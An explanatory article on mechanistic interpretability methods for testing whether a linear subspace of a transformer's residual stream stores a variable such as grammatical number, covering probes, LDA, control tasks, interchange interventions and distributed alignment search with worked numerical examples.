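# Evidence that a subspace of the residual stream stores a variable

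## What the claim says

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They often claim that a language model stores some variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, in a small linear subspace of its activations at a particular layer. If the claim is true, an observer can read the variable while the model runs, and can change it and predict what the model will then write. Several kinds of experiment can make the claim look true when it is false, so the claim's exact content matters.

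### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, works on text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token position the model holds a vector, a list of d numbers. The list begins as a fixed entry that the model looks up for the token, and a stack of layers then changes it step by step. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Both kinds of component leave the existing vector in place and add to it. In simplified form, with h for the vector,

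h ← h + W_out f(W_in h),

where the matrix W_in reads from the vector, f is whatever the component computes (for attention heads it also takes in the vectors at other positions), and W_out writes the result back. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible token.

The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. Its width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, and layers can keep their information separate by writing it along different directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) traced this communication in two language models, where some layers wrote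 features into low-dimensional subspaces and later layers read them.

This design does not favour the individual coordinates. For any rotation R, we can replace every h by Rh, every reading matrix W_in by W_in Rᵀ and every writing matrix W_out by R W_out without changing the outputs, because each component still receives W_in Rᵀ R h = W_in h. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a small language model after making its normalization step independent of the axes, and its loss barely changed.

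Training breaks the symmetry to some extent. In large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, points out that rotating a network, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model as training without rotation under plain gradient descent, but a different one under Adam. Still, a few large coordinates are no reason to expect a variable such as grammatical number to lie along a single coordinate. It may lie along any direction, so a search for it has to consider all of them.

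### Subspaces and projections

A k-dimensional subspace is the span of k vectors of length one at right angles to each other, which form the columns of a matrix V with d rows. For an activation h, the product Vᵀh gives its k coordinates in the subspace. Multiplying those coordinates by V gives a vector with d entries, so the matrix P = VVᵀ projects h onto the subspace. Ph is the part of h inside the subspace, and h − Ph is the rest.

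With d = 2 and k = 1, let V be the single column (0.6, 0.8). Then P has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Suppose four sentences give these activations:

| Subject | Activation h | Coordinate Vᵀh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| singular | (2, 1) | 2 |
| singular | (−1, 3.25) | 2 |
| plural | (0, −2.5) | −2 |
| plural | (−5, 1.25) | −2 |

The coordinate along V separates the singular sentences from the plural ones perfectly, but no threshold on either axis does. The activation (2, 1) is the sum of (1.2, 1.6), which lies in the subspace, and a remainder of (0.8, −0.6), which could hold something unrelated, such as tense.

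The choice of V for a given subspace is also arbitrary. Rotating the k columns among themselves changes the coordinates but not P, so a claim about a subspace is a claim about P.

### The linear assumption

The claim assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly. The general form of this assumption, that networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space, is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong version as almost certainly false for transformers. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle still fits inside a two-dimensional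 subspace, so a subspace claim about weekdays could be true even though no single direction gives the day. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that they meant other features.

Lee and colleagues want the hypothesis stated for one feature at a time, with the model, the location and the data fixed. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result, as an example in their survey shows. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

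Even where linearity holds, "the direction of number" can mean either the direction along which a model writes number or the direction along which a component reads it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a sum h = Σ zᵢaᵢ of feature values zᵢ times writing directions aᵢ, from linear accessibility, where some reading direction bᵢ recovers each value, zᵢ ≈ bᵢ·h. The two directions can differ. Suppose a model writes number along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8). A component that reads number without interference from tense must read along (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the tense direction and 37 degrees from the direction along which the model wrote number. Projecting onto a single subspace with P = VVᵀ uses the same directions for reading and writing.

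### The parts of the claim

Subject–verb agreement is the standard test case. In *The author that the teachers admire is happy*, the verb must agree with *author*, not the nearer noun *teachers*. *Under the Hood* (2018) calls such an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, studied sentences of this type in BERT, a 12-layer transformer with d = 768 that fills in a blanked-out word. They fitted an eight-dimensional subspace to the activations and pushed the layer 8 activations at every position towards the opposite number. BERT preferred the right verb form 91.7% of the time before the edit and the wrong one 84.6% of the time after it.

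A claim such as "layer 8 stores whether the subject is singular or plural" implies a specific location (a layer and a token position), a subspace, and a variable with its possible values. It also implies that later layers read the subspace, and that they do so on natural inputs. Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

The claim must also name the right place. A model might store number in the named subspace, but by layer 8 only at the verb's position and no longer at the subject's. Editing the subject's position at that layer would then change a position that no longer stores number. BERT comes close to this in its upper layers. Hao and Linzen saw no effect in layers 10–12 when they fitted the subspace on subject positions, but accuracy fell to 7.6% at layer 12 when they fitted it on the verb's position.

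The model may also store grammatical number at the right place but along a different direction from the one the claim names. Most English plurals end in *-s*, so a researcher who compares *author* with *authors* may find a direction that records the spelling instead. Later layers would not use that direction when choosing the verb, and the researcher would discover the mistake only by testing nouns like *children*, which are plural but don't end in *-s*.

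A mistaken variable is harder to notice, because everything else in the claim is correct. The coordinates might give the number of the most recent noun instead of the subject. A model built that way would write *my newt near the elephants run*. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained transformers on sentences where the verb agreed with both the subject and the most recent noun, and the models systematically failed to learn the rule based on the subject. No experiment can tell the two variables apart unless its test sentences include attractors, such as *elephants* here. The listed values can be wrong too. Apart from *be*, English verbs mark only the third person singular, so a model could store "third person singular or not" and treat *you* as plural even when it means one person.

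Later layers may also never read the subspace. An attention head in layer 5 may already have copied the number to the verb's position, in which case the trace at the subject's position in layer 8 is a leftover. Such leftovers should be common, since additions to the residual stream persist until something cancels them. A simple classifier would recover the number perfectly from a leftover, but deleting the leftover would not change the model's output.

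The claim also covers natural inputs, where the model may not use the coordinate the way an intervention suggests. For example, the coordinate might range from −2 to 2 on ordinary sentences, while the neurons that favour plural verbs respond to it only below −10. Setting it to −15 would then produce plural verbs every time, even though the model chooses its verbs some other way on ordinary text.

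In some models, researchers have found most of what the claim describes. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traced subject-verb agreement to a single attention head in layer 13, which writes the subject's number into a one-dimensional subspace at the last position. Later MLP neurons read that direction and promote the matching verb forms. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Pythia-1b, where one head transports number and neurons promote or suppress particular verb forms.

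### Four grades of claim

People who say that a subspace "represents" number may mean much less than the full claim. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature*, sort such statements into four grades. For this example, the grades are as follows.

- Association: the coordinates in the subspace differ between singular and plural subjects.
- Control: moving the coordinates, by whatever amount, changes the verb.
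- Sufficiency: giving a singular sentence the coordinates that a matched plural sentence naturally produces is enough to bring about the plural verb.
- Use: the model's own choice of verb depends on the coordinates.

Evidence for one grade of the claim does not establish the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position* about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. Even if an edit at that layer causes refusal, this shows that the edit works under the tested conditions, not that the experimenter has found the refusal mechanism.

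Hao and Linzen's main result looks weaker as evidence of sufficiency. Their edit replaces h with h − αPh, which turns each coordinate λ into (1 − α)λ. Setting α = 2 gives the mirror image, −λ, a plausible stand-in for the opposite grammatical number. The figures above come from α = 5, which gives −4λ, four times as far out as the mirror image. They are good evidence of control, but the runs at α = 2 matter more for sufficiency. Hao and Linzen report the same pattern in those runs, with a smaller effect.

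Saying that a subspace stores a variable is a stronger claim than saying that it influences behaviour. A subspace influences behaviour if changing it shifts the output at all, which almost any large edit does. When Hao and Linzen edited the representations of words other than nouns and verbs along random eight-dimensional subspaces, BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, rose by a factor of 52.8 on average. The same edit along the number subspace left perplexity unchanged. A subspace stores number if its values correspond to the variable's values, so that writing "plural" produces a plural verb. Because there are two verb forms to choose from, an edit that merely disrupts the model gives an accuracy near 50%, and only an accuracy near zero indicates that the edit wrote the opposite number. Hao and Linzen draw a similar contrast based on the size of the effect. They say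 that earlier edits, which lowered accuracy by at most 35 percentage points, showed that linear encodings influence the verb, whereas their own edits show that the encoding determines it.

### One variable in several places

If layer 8 stores number, other layers may store it too, and layer 8 may store it at more than one position. The residual stream carries information forward through the layers, attention copies it between positions, and sentences often express the same information twice. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's position in layer 8, accuracy stayed at or above 57.5%. Splitting the sentences by type showed why. In *The author that the teachers admire is happy*, only the subject itself marks its number, and editing that one position in any of layers 0–6 brought accuracy close to zero. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the verb *admires* also marks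 it. Editing the subject's position had no effect in these sentences, and neither did editing the subject and *admires* together.

Models may also compute the same variable more than once. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no single circuit whose removal substantially impaired agreement, and suggests that several circuits may each compute the subject's number.

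Copies complicate the grades because one copy can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of use, or the reverse. If either of two copies is enough to determine the verb's form, removing one changes nothing, even though the model ordinarily reads both. If the verb changes only when both copies change, installing a plural value in one does nothing, even though the model depends on each. A null result at one place is therefore little evidence about the variable elsewhere, and Che and Li accordingly measure sufficiency and use with separate experiments.

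### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the theory that makes "the model computes this variable" precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats an algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network if the two respond alike to matched interventions. Here the algorithm finds the subject's number N and then picks the verb that agrees with N. If we run it on a sentence about *the author* but overwrite N with its value for *the authors*, it returns *are*. The matching intervention runs the network on the same sentence (the base) and replaces the part of its activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from a sentence about *the authors* (the source): h_new = (I − P)h_base + Ph_source, where I is the identity matrix. With the numbers from the table, a base of (2, 1) and a source of (0, −2.5) give (−0.4, −2.2), which keeps the base's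 remainder but has the source's plural coordinate, −2. If the network now prefers *are*, and matches the algorithm on other pairs too, the algorithm describes it at this level of detail. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and algorithm agree. Distributed alignment search learns V to maximize this agreement.

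The restriction to linear subspaces is important. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between activations and variables may be arbitrarily complex. They also found maps with 100% interchange intervention accuracy for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Requiring a linear subspace rules out such maps, but it also misses any variable that the model encodes in some other way.

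## Subspaces found by decoding

Testing a subspace claim requires a candidate subspace V. The easiest way to get one is to run the model on a few hundred sentences, record the activation at one layer and position, label each sentence with the variable's value, and fit V to the activations and labels. Methods for fitting V optimize different objectives, so they can return different subspaces from the same data. None of them runs the model's later layers, so they can't show whether those layers use V.

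### Variables with two values

For singular and plural, the simplest candidate is the difference of class means, δ = μ_plural − μ_singular. The two means lie furthest apart along this direction. Features that are equally common in both classes cancel out, but any feature that is more common in one class contributes to δ, even if it is unrelated to number. In the earlier example, the model represents plural number as (1, 0) and past tense as (0.6, 0.8). If past tense is 50 percentage points more common in the plural sentences, the mean difference is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4), which is 17 degrees from the plural direction. Balancing tense across the two classes removes this error.

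Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes account of the spread within each class. It maximizes

(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class, and the solution is w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ. In the unbalanced data, tense varies within each class, so LDA penalizes directions that pick it up. If there is little other noise, it returns (1, −0.75), the direction that reads number without interference from tense.

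A linear probe is usually a logistic regression, p(plural) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps the score w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible, often with a penalty on large weights. Marks and Tegmark (2023) proved in *The Geometry of Truth* that for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and unlimited data, the probe's direction is the LDA direction. But with thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred sentences, some hyperplane usually separates the training data perfectly. An unpenalized probe then converges to the separator with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it.

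### A case where the methods disagree

Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], and their means differ by δ = (1, 0). Then Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −0.8)/0.36, which is at an angle of arccos(1/√1.64), about 39 degrees, to the mean difference.

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it doesn't help predict number. But it shares most of its noise with the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap between the means at 1.

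| Method | Direction | Gap between means, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 69% |
| LDA, or a probe with enough data | (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 80% |
| First principal component of all activations | (1, 0.86) | 0.57 | 61% |

If the means were four times as far apart, the first two directions would not change, but their accuracies would rise to 97.7% and 99.96%. A reader could not tell from these accuracies that the directions are 39 degrees apart.

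With balanced data, the mean difference estimates the direction along which the model writes the variable, while LDA estimates a good direction for reading it. Multiplying the LDA direction by Σ gives the direction of the mean difference: Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0). The choice matters when an experimenter edits activations, because adding a positive multiple of (1, −0.8) to a singular activation also lowers its second coordinate, where singular and plural sentences do not differ on average.

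Marks and Tegmark found such a practical difference between two directions that separate true statements from false ones. They fitted both directions to statements about cities and added each to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference direction closed 77% of the gap between the model's true-or-false outputs on false and on true statements, while the logistic regression direction closed 13%, although they report very similar classification accuracy for the two. In the 70B model, the two directions performed almost equally, closing 58% and 55% of the gap respectively.

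### More values, and the choice of k

For a variable with m values, such as a digit, the counterpart of the mean difference is a principal component analysis of the m class means. Row j of a matrix C is the mean for value j minus the overall mean, multiplied by √(n_j/n), where n_j of the n examples have value j. The leading right singular vectors of C are the directions along which the means vary most. The rows satisfy one linear constraint, so there are at most m − 1 such directions, and with two values the method returns the direction of the mean difference. LDA generalizes to the leading eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹CᵀC, with the same limit of m − 1, so it returns at most one direction for grammatical number, which has two values.

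Principal component analysis of all the activations, without labels, picks out the directions of highest variance, whatever the source of that variance. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained probes to tell ten languages apart in several model families. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, the probes had about 9% accuracy, near chance, on the components that held 98% of the variance, and at least 99% on the discarded remainder. The OPT and XGLM models showed no such reversal.

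The limit m − 1 does not determine k. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied arithmetic in three language models. To choose k, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, recomputed the singular values of C each time, and kept the leading directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile of those from the shuffled labels. The subspaces had a median of nine dimensions.

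In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead chose k by accuracy on held-out questions. Their variable was whether an answer is correct. They used partial least squares, which picks directions by their covariance with the label and can return several even for a binary variable. They scored each subspace by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. In GPT-2, the AUC was 0.72 with one dimension, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. In all 11 models, the AUC peaked between two and eight dimensions.

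Both rules depend on the amount of data. With more examples, shuffling detects smaller differences between means, and a probe can use more dimensions before it overfits. So k measures how many directions can be estimated from the labeled examples, which may differ from the number the model uses. Cho and colleagues do not establish what their two to eight dimensions encode.

### Partitioning the space without labels

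Methods that need labels find only variables that somebody has thought to look for. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, divide the whole activation space without any. Their method learns a rotation R and cuts the coordinates of Rh into blocks. Within each block it finds every activation's nearest neighbour, and gradient descent adjusts R to minimize

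(1/n) Σ_s Σ_i dist(block s of Rh_i, its nearest neighbour in block s).

This favours blocks in which the activations form clusters. A variable takes only one value at a time, so if two variables with ten values each have separate blocks, each block contains about ten clusters. A block that mixes the two contains up to a hundred, one for each combination of values, so the nearest neighbour tends to be further away. Huang and Hahn also give a looser, information-theoretic reading, in which the method makes the blocks as statistically independent as a rotation can.

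Merging determines the block sizes. Training starts with small blocks of equal size and merges any two whose mutual information, divided by their combined dimension, exceeds a threshold. It ends when no such pair is left.

Huang and Hahn tested the partition on five pieces of information that earlier work had traced through GPT-2 small, such as the identity of the previous token. They swapped one block at a time between inputs and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was (0 for an even spread across blocks, near 1 for a single block). The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.38 for the better of two versions based on principal components. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory, but the name of a sentence's subject scored 0.50 before any adjustment for block size. In the layer 4 residual stream, separate blocks held the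 current token, the previous token, the position and the topic.

The method is still too coarse for grammatical number. Its blocks start at 32 dimensions or more, and Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values to occupy much smaller subspaces. A researcher must also work out what each block represents by reading inputs that have similar coordinates in that block.

### Comparing two subspaces

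If two methods return orthonormal bases V₁ and V₂, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to that first pair, and so on, giving as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Two lines have a single principal angle, which is 39 degrees in the example above.

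The smallest angle alone can be misleading, since two nine-dimensional subspaces that share one direction have a smallest angle of zero even if their other eight dimensions are unrelated. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) instead uses the mean squared cosine over all the angles, ‖V₁ᵀV₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂), where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of V₁ᵀV₂. This measure is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other.

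An angle between two subspaces means little without a baseline, which is the angle between random subspaces with the same d and k. Random lines in a plane are 45 degrees apart on average, so 39 degrees is unremarkable there. In a residual stream with d = 4,096, the cosine between two random lines is typically around 1/√d = 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees, so 39 degrees would be very close agreement. The baseline falls as k grows. In the same residual stream, the smallest angle between two random subspaces is about 85 degrees for k = 9 and about 72 degrees for k = 100.

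Kumar and colleagues counted two arithmetic concepts as overlapping if the smallest angle between their subspaces was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same dimensions. Between 78% and 91% of concept pairs overlapped by this criterion, partly because the concepts are functions of the same digits. An angle well below the random baseline therefore can't establish that two subspaces store the same variable.

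### Controls for a decoding result

A classifier can easily reach high accuracy when there are more dimensions than examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fitted a classifier to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive, in models with thousands of dimensions. In 47 or more dimensions, a hyperplane can divide 48 points in general position in any way, so accuracy on those prompts is not evidence about the model. The paper therefore treats this accuracy as showing only that the prompt set is separable, and trains the same kind of classifier on innocuous topics, such as food and technology, for comparison.

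Held-out data solve this problem only if the split keeps related examples together. A probe for number trained on *authors* can rely on the word's identity when the same word appears in a test sentence, so the test should use new nouns. Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, but their probes still often failed on other datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUC of 0.18–0.47 on HaluEval, which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and their direction was almost at right angles to the first.

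A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorizing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained probes to predict it from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence that ELMo represents part of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

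*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because a control task gives a word like *love* a single tag, while real sentences use it as both noun and verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. A more targeted control shuffles the real labels within groups that share a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control for token position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat their controls.

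An untrained network is a useful control because its input embeddings may already encode the variable. *Author* and *authors* have different embeddings, and in a transformer the residual stream carries that difference forward even if the layers add only noise. Hewitt and Liang predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares each probe with probes on 100 random reinitializations of the network. In Pythia-160m, a probe for the coordinates of named places still explained about 38% of the variance at the last layer when everything above the trained embeddings was randomized.

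Researchers often rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of one before fitting a probe, then divide the probe's weights by the original standard deviations to return to the raw space. The resulting weights give the same scores, but they make a poor direction for an edit. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and number shifts each by one standard deviation. The mean difference is (10, 0.1). The probe gives the rescaled coordinates equal weights, which become (0.1, 10) in the raw space, 89 degrees from the mean difference. Deleting that direction removes little except the second coordinate, which hardly varies.

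In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) describes this problem in Mamba, a non-transformer language model, fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but the activations had no more energy along that direction than along a random one, so the result doesn't show whether the model used the variable. Jiang now disregards single-direction deletions when the energy along the deleted direction is less than three times the energy along a random one.

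### What perfect decoding leaves open

A decoding method uses only activations and labels. If two networks had identical activations at layer 8 but different weights from layer 9 on, every method in this section would return the same subspace with the same accuracy for both, even if only one network used the variable. Jiang gives an example in which a model writes a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y). The mean difference lies along (1, 1). A later layer that reads along (1, 0) receives y, but one that reads along (1, −1) always receives zero.

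Real models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer using only trials that the model had got wrong, and the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time. The information was still in the residual stream when the model had almost no computation left to use it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. Deleting features in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs, while deleting the same number of features found only in the first group flipped 6%.

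*Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, reports a sharper contrast between decoding and intervention in Qwen3-14B. The prompts introduced up to six people, and probes on the name tokens recovered each person's place in the order with 98% accuracy. Swapping two names' activations along the top three dimensions of the probes' weights changed none of the model's answers. Swapping them in a three-dimensional subspace found with a variant of distributed alignment search, which trains on the effect of the swap, flipped 86% of the answers. jackransome calls these results preliminary, and the top three dimensions may have missed some of the information the probes used.

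Agreement between two decoding methods can't show whether later layers read a subspace, because neither method runs those layers. Much of the agreement is also guaranteed by algebra. With two values, the principal component of the class means is the mean difference. With Gaussian classes of equal covariance, logistic regression and LDA converge on the same direction. All four methods use the same activations and labels, so they would all pick up leftover information that no later layer reads. Agreement does help to rule out an error in one fitting procedure, such as an overfitted probe.

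## Subspaces found by swapping activations

An interchange intervention runs the layers above the candidate subspace, so unlike decoding, it can test whether those layers respond to a swap as the claim predicts. Gradient descent can then search for the subspace whose swaps give the predicted outputs most often. This search can score fairly well even when no subspace stores the variable, so its scores mean little without baselines.

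### One swap, step by step

The earlier formula for an interchange intervention can be rearranged as

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

In the earlier example, with V = (0.6, 0.8), a base about *the author* and a source about *the authors*, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the source and record the activation at the chosen layer and position, (0, −2.5).
2. Run the model on the base up to the same place, where the activation is (2, 1).
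3. Subtract the base from the source, which gives (−2, −3.5).
4. Project the difference onto the subspace. Its coordinate along V is −4, so the projection is (−2.4, −3.2).
5. Add the projection to the base's activation, which gives (−0.4, −2.2).
6. Continue the base's run from this new activation and compare the scores for *is* and *are*.

The swap changes nothing if the source and the base have the same coordinate, however much the two sentences differ otherwise. The new coordinate also comes from the model's activation on a real sentence, unlike the coordinates in Hao and Linzen's largest edits. But the model may never produce that coordinate together with the rest of the base's activation.

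The result depends heavily on the directions chosen. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network receives two truth values, p and q, coded as 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, h = p(0.94, 0.34) + q(−0.34, 0.94), and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. In the base input, p is false and q is true. In the source input, both are true. If an algorithm stores p and q separately, replacing the base value of p with the source value makes it return "true".

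Swapping the first neuron changes the base's activations from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94). These sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false", which doesn't match the algorithm. Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". An experimenter who swapped only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store p.

### Distributed alignment search

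Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds such directions by gradient descent. For the claim about number, it works as follows:

1. Write down the algorithm: find the subject's number N, then choose the verb form that agrees with N.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source sentences. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with N taken from the source, and record the output y* that it predicts.
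3. Choose a layer, a position and a dimension k. Start from a random d × d orthogonal matrix R, whose first k rows are the columns of V.
4. Run the model on each base with the swap in place, and compute the loss −Σ log p(y* | base, swap). Adjust R to lower the loss, and leave the model's own weights frozen.
5. When the loss stops falling, run swaps on pairs that played no part in training. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the model answers y*.

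An orthogonal matrix R rotates activations without stretching them, and its transpose reverses the rotation, so swapping some of the rotated coordinates leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the leftover coordinates as an extra block for activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour.

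The choice of pairs determines what DAS can learn. If every source had the opposite number from its base, any swap that reliably reversed the verb would score 100%, regardless of its effect on the subject's number. Roughly half the sources should therefore have the same number as their base, so that the correct swap leaves the verb unchanged. The pairs must also distinguish the subject's number from other variables that could determine the verb, such as the number of the nearest noun.

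R has d² entries, but the swap depends only on P. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) free parameters. With d = 4,096, that is 4,095 parameters for a single direction and about 4.2 million for a subspace with d/2 dimensions. A wide subspace can fit a few thousand training pairs by accident, which is why held-out pairs matter in step 5.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

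Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task with an obvious algorithm. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. They trained small three-layer networks to perfect accuracy and tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task. These algorithms differ in what they store along the way: both equalities (w = x and y = z), only the left equality (w = x), or only the object w. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the IIA was:

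| Stored variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The object w | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is 50%, so the network appears to store both equalities in layer 1 and never to store w in a form that can be swapped. For the algorithm that stores both equalities, swapping groups of neurons instead of learned directions gave at most 60% when the groups were chosen by search, and at most 73% when they were the neurons closest to the directions DAS had found.

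Geiger and colleagues computed these figures on the training pairs and took the best of three random starts. The 100% came from two blocks of eight dimensions, which together fill the whole 16-dimensional layer rather than a small subspace of it. The narrower subspaces, which scored 88% with one dimension per variable and 97% with two, are better evidence for a subspace claim. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with held-out pairs and found a similar pattern, with a large drop in layer 3.

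IIA can be perfect even when the variable is misdescribed. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as *car* in place of *taxi*. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% IIA. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that half of its dimensions carried the identity of one of the words, with 98% IIA. The subspace held both words, so swapping its contents also swapped the relation between them. The same test for the identity of w in the subspace for w = x reached only 51% IIA.

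### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca study

DAS leaves k to the experimenter, who would in principle have to train a new rotation for every value from 1 to d. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with R. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight m_i between 0 and 1 and blends the two activations:

(Rh′)_i = (1 − m_i)(Rh_base)_i + m_i(Rh_source)_i.

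For a single variable, coordinate i has a weight of approximately σ((b − i)/β), where b is a learned boundary and β is a temperature that falls towards zero during training. With b = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 110 has a weight of 0.27. Moving b slightly changes both weights and hence the loss, so gradient descent can adjust b. At β = 1, the two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, Boundless DAS sets every weight to 0 or 1, so the blend becomes an ordinary swap again. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to the residual stream.

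Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount and told the model to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms:

- Left boundary: store whether the amount is above the lower limit.
- Left and right boundary: store that, and also whether the amount is below the upper limit.
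- Midpoint distance: store the midpoint of the range, then compare the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- Bracket identity: store the range itself.

Wu and colleagues trained a rotation at seven layers and at every token from the amount onwards. The best IIA was 90% for the left boundary and 86% for both boundaries, but 70% for the midpoint and 72% for the bracket. Scores for the boundary algorithms were high around layer 10 shortly after the amount, dropped at the next few tokens, and rose again at the last token in the upper layers. Wu and colleagues infer that the model computes the comparisons soon after reading the amount and later copies them to the position where it answers.

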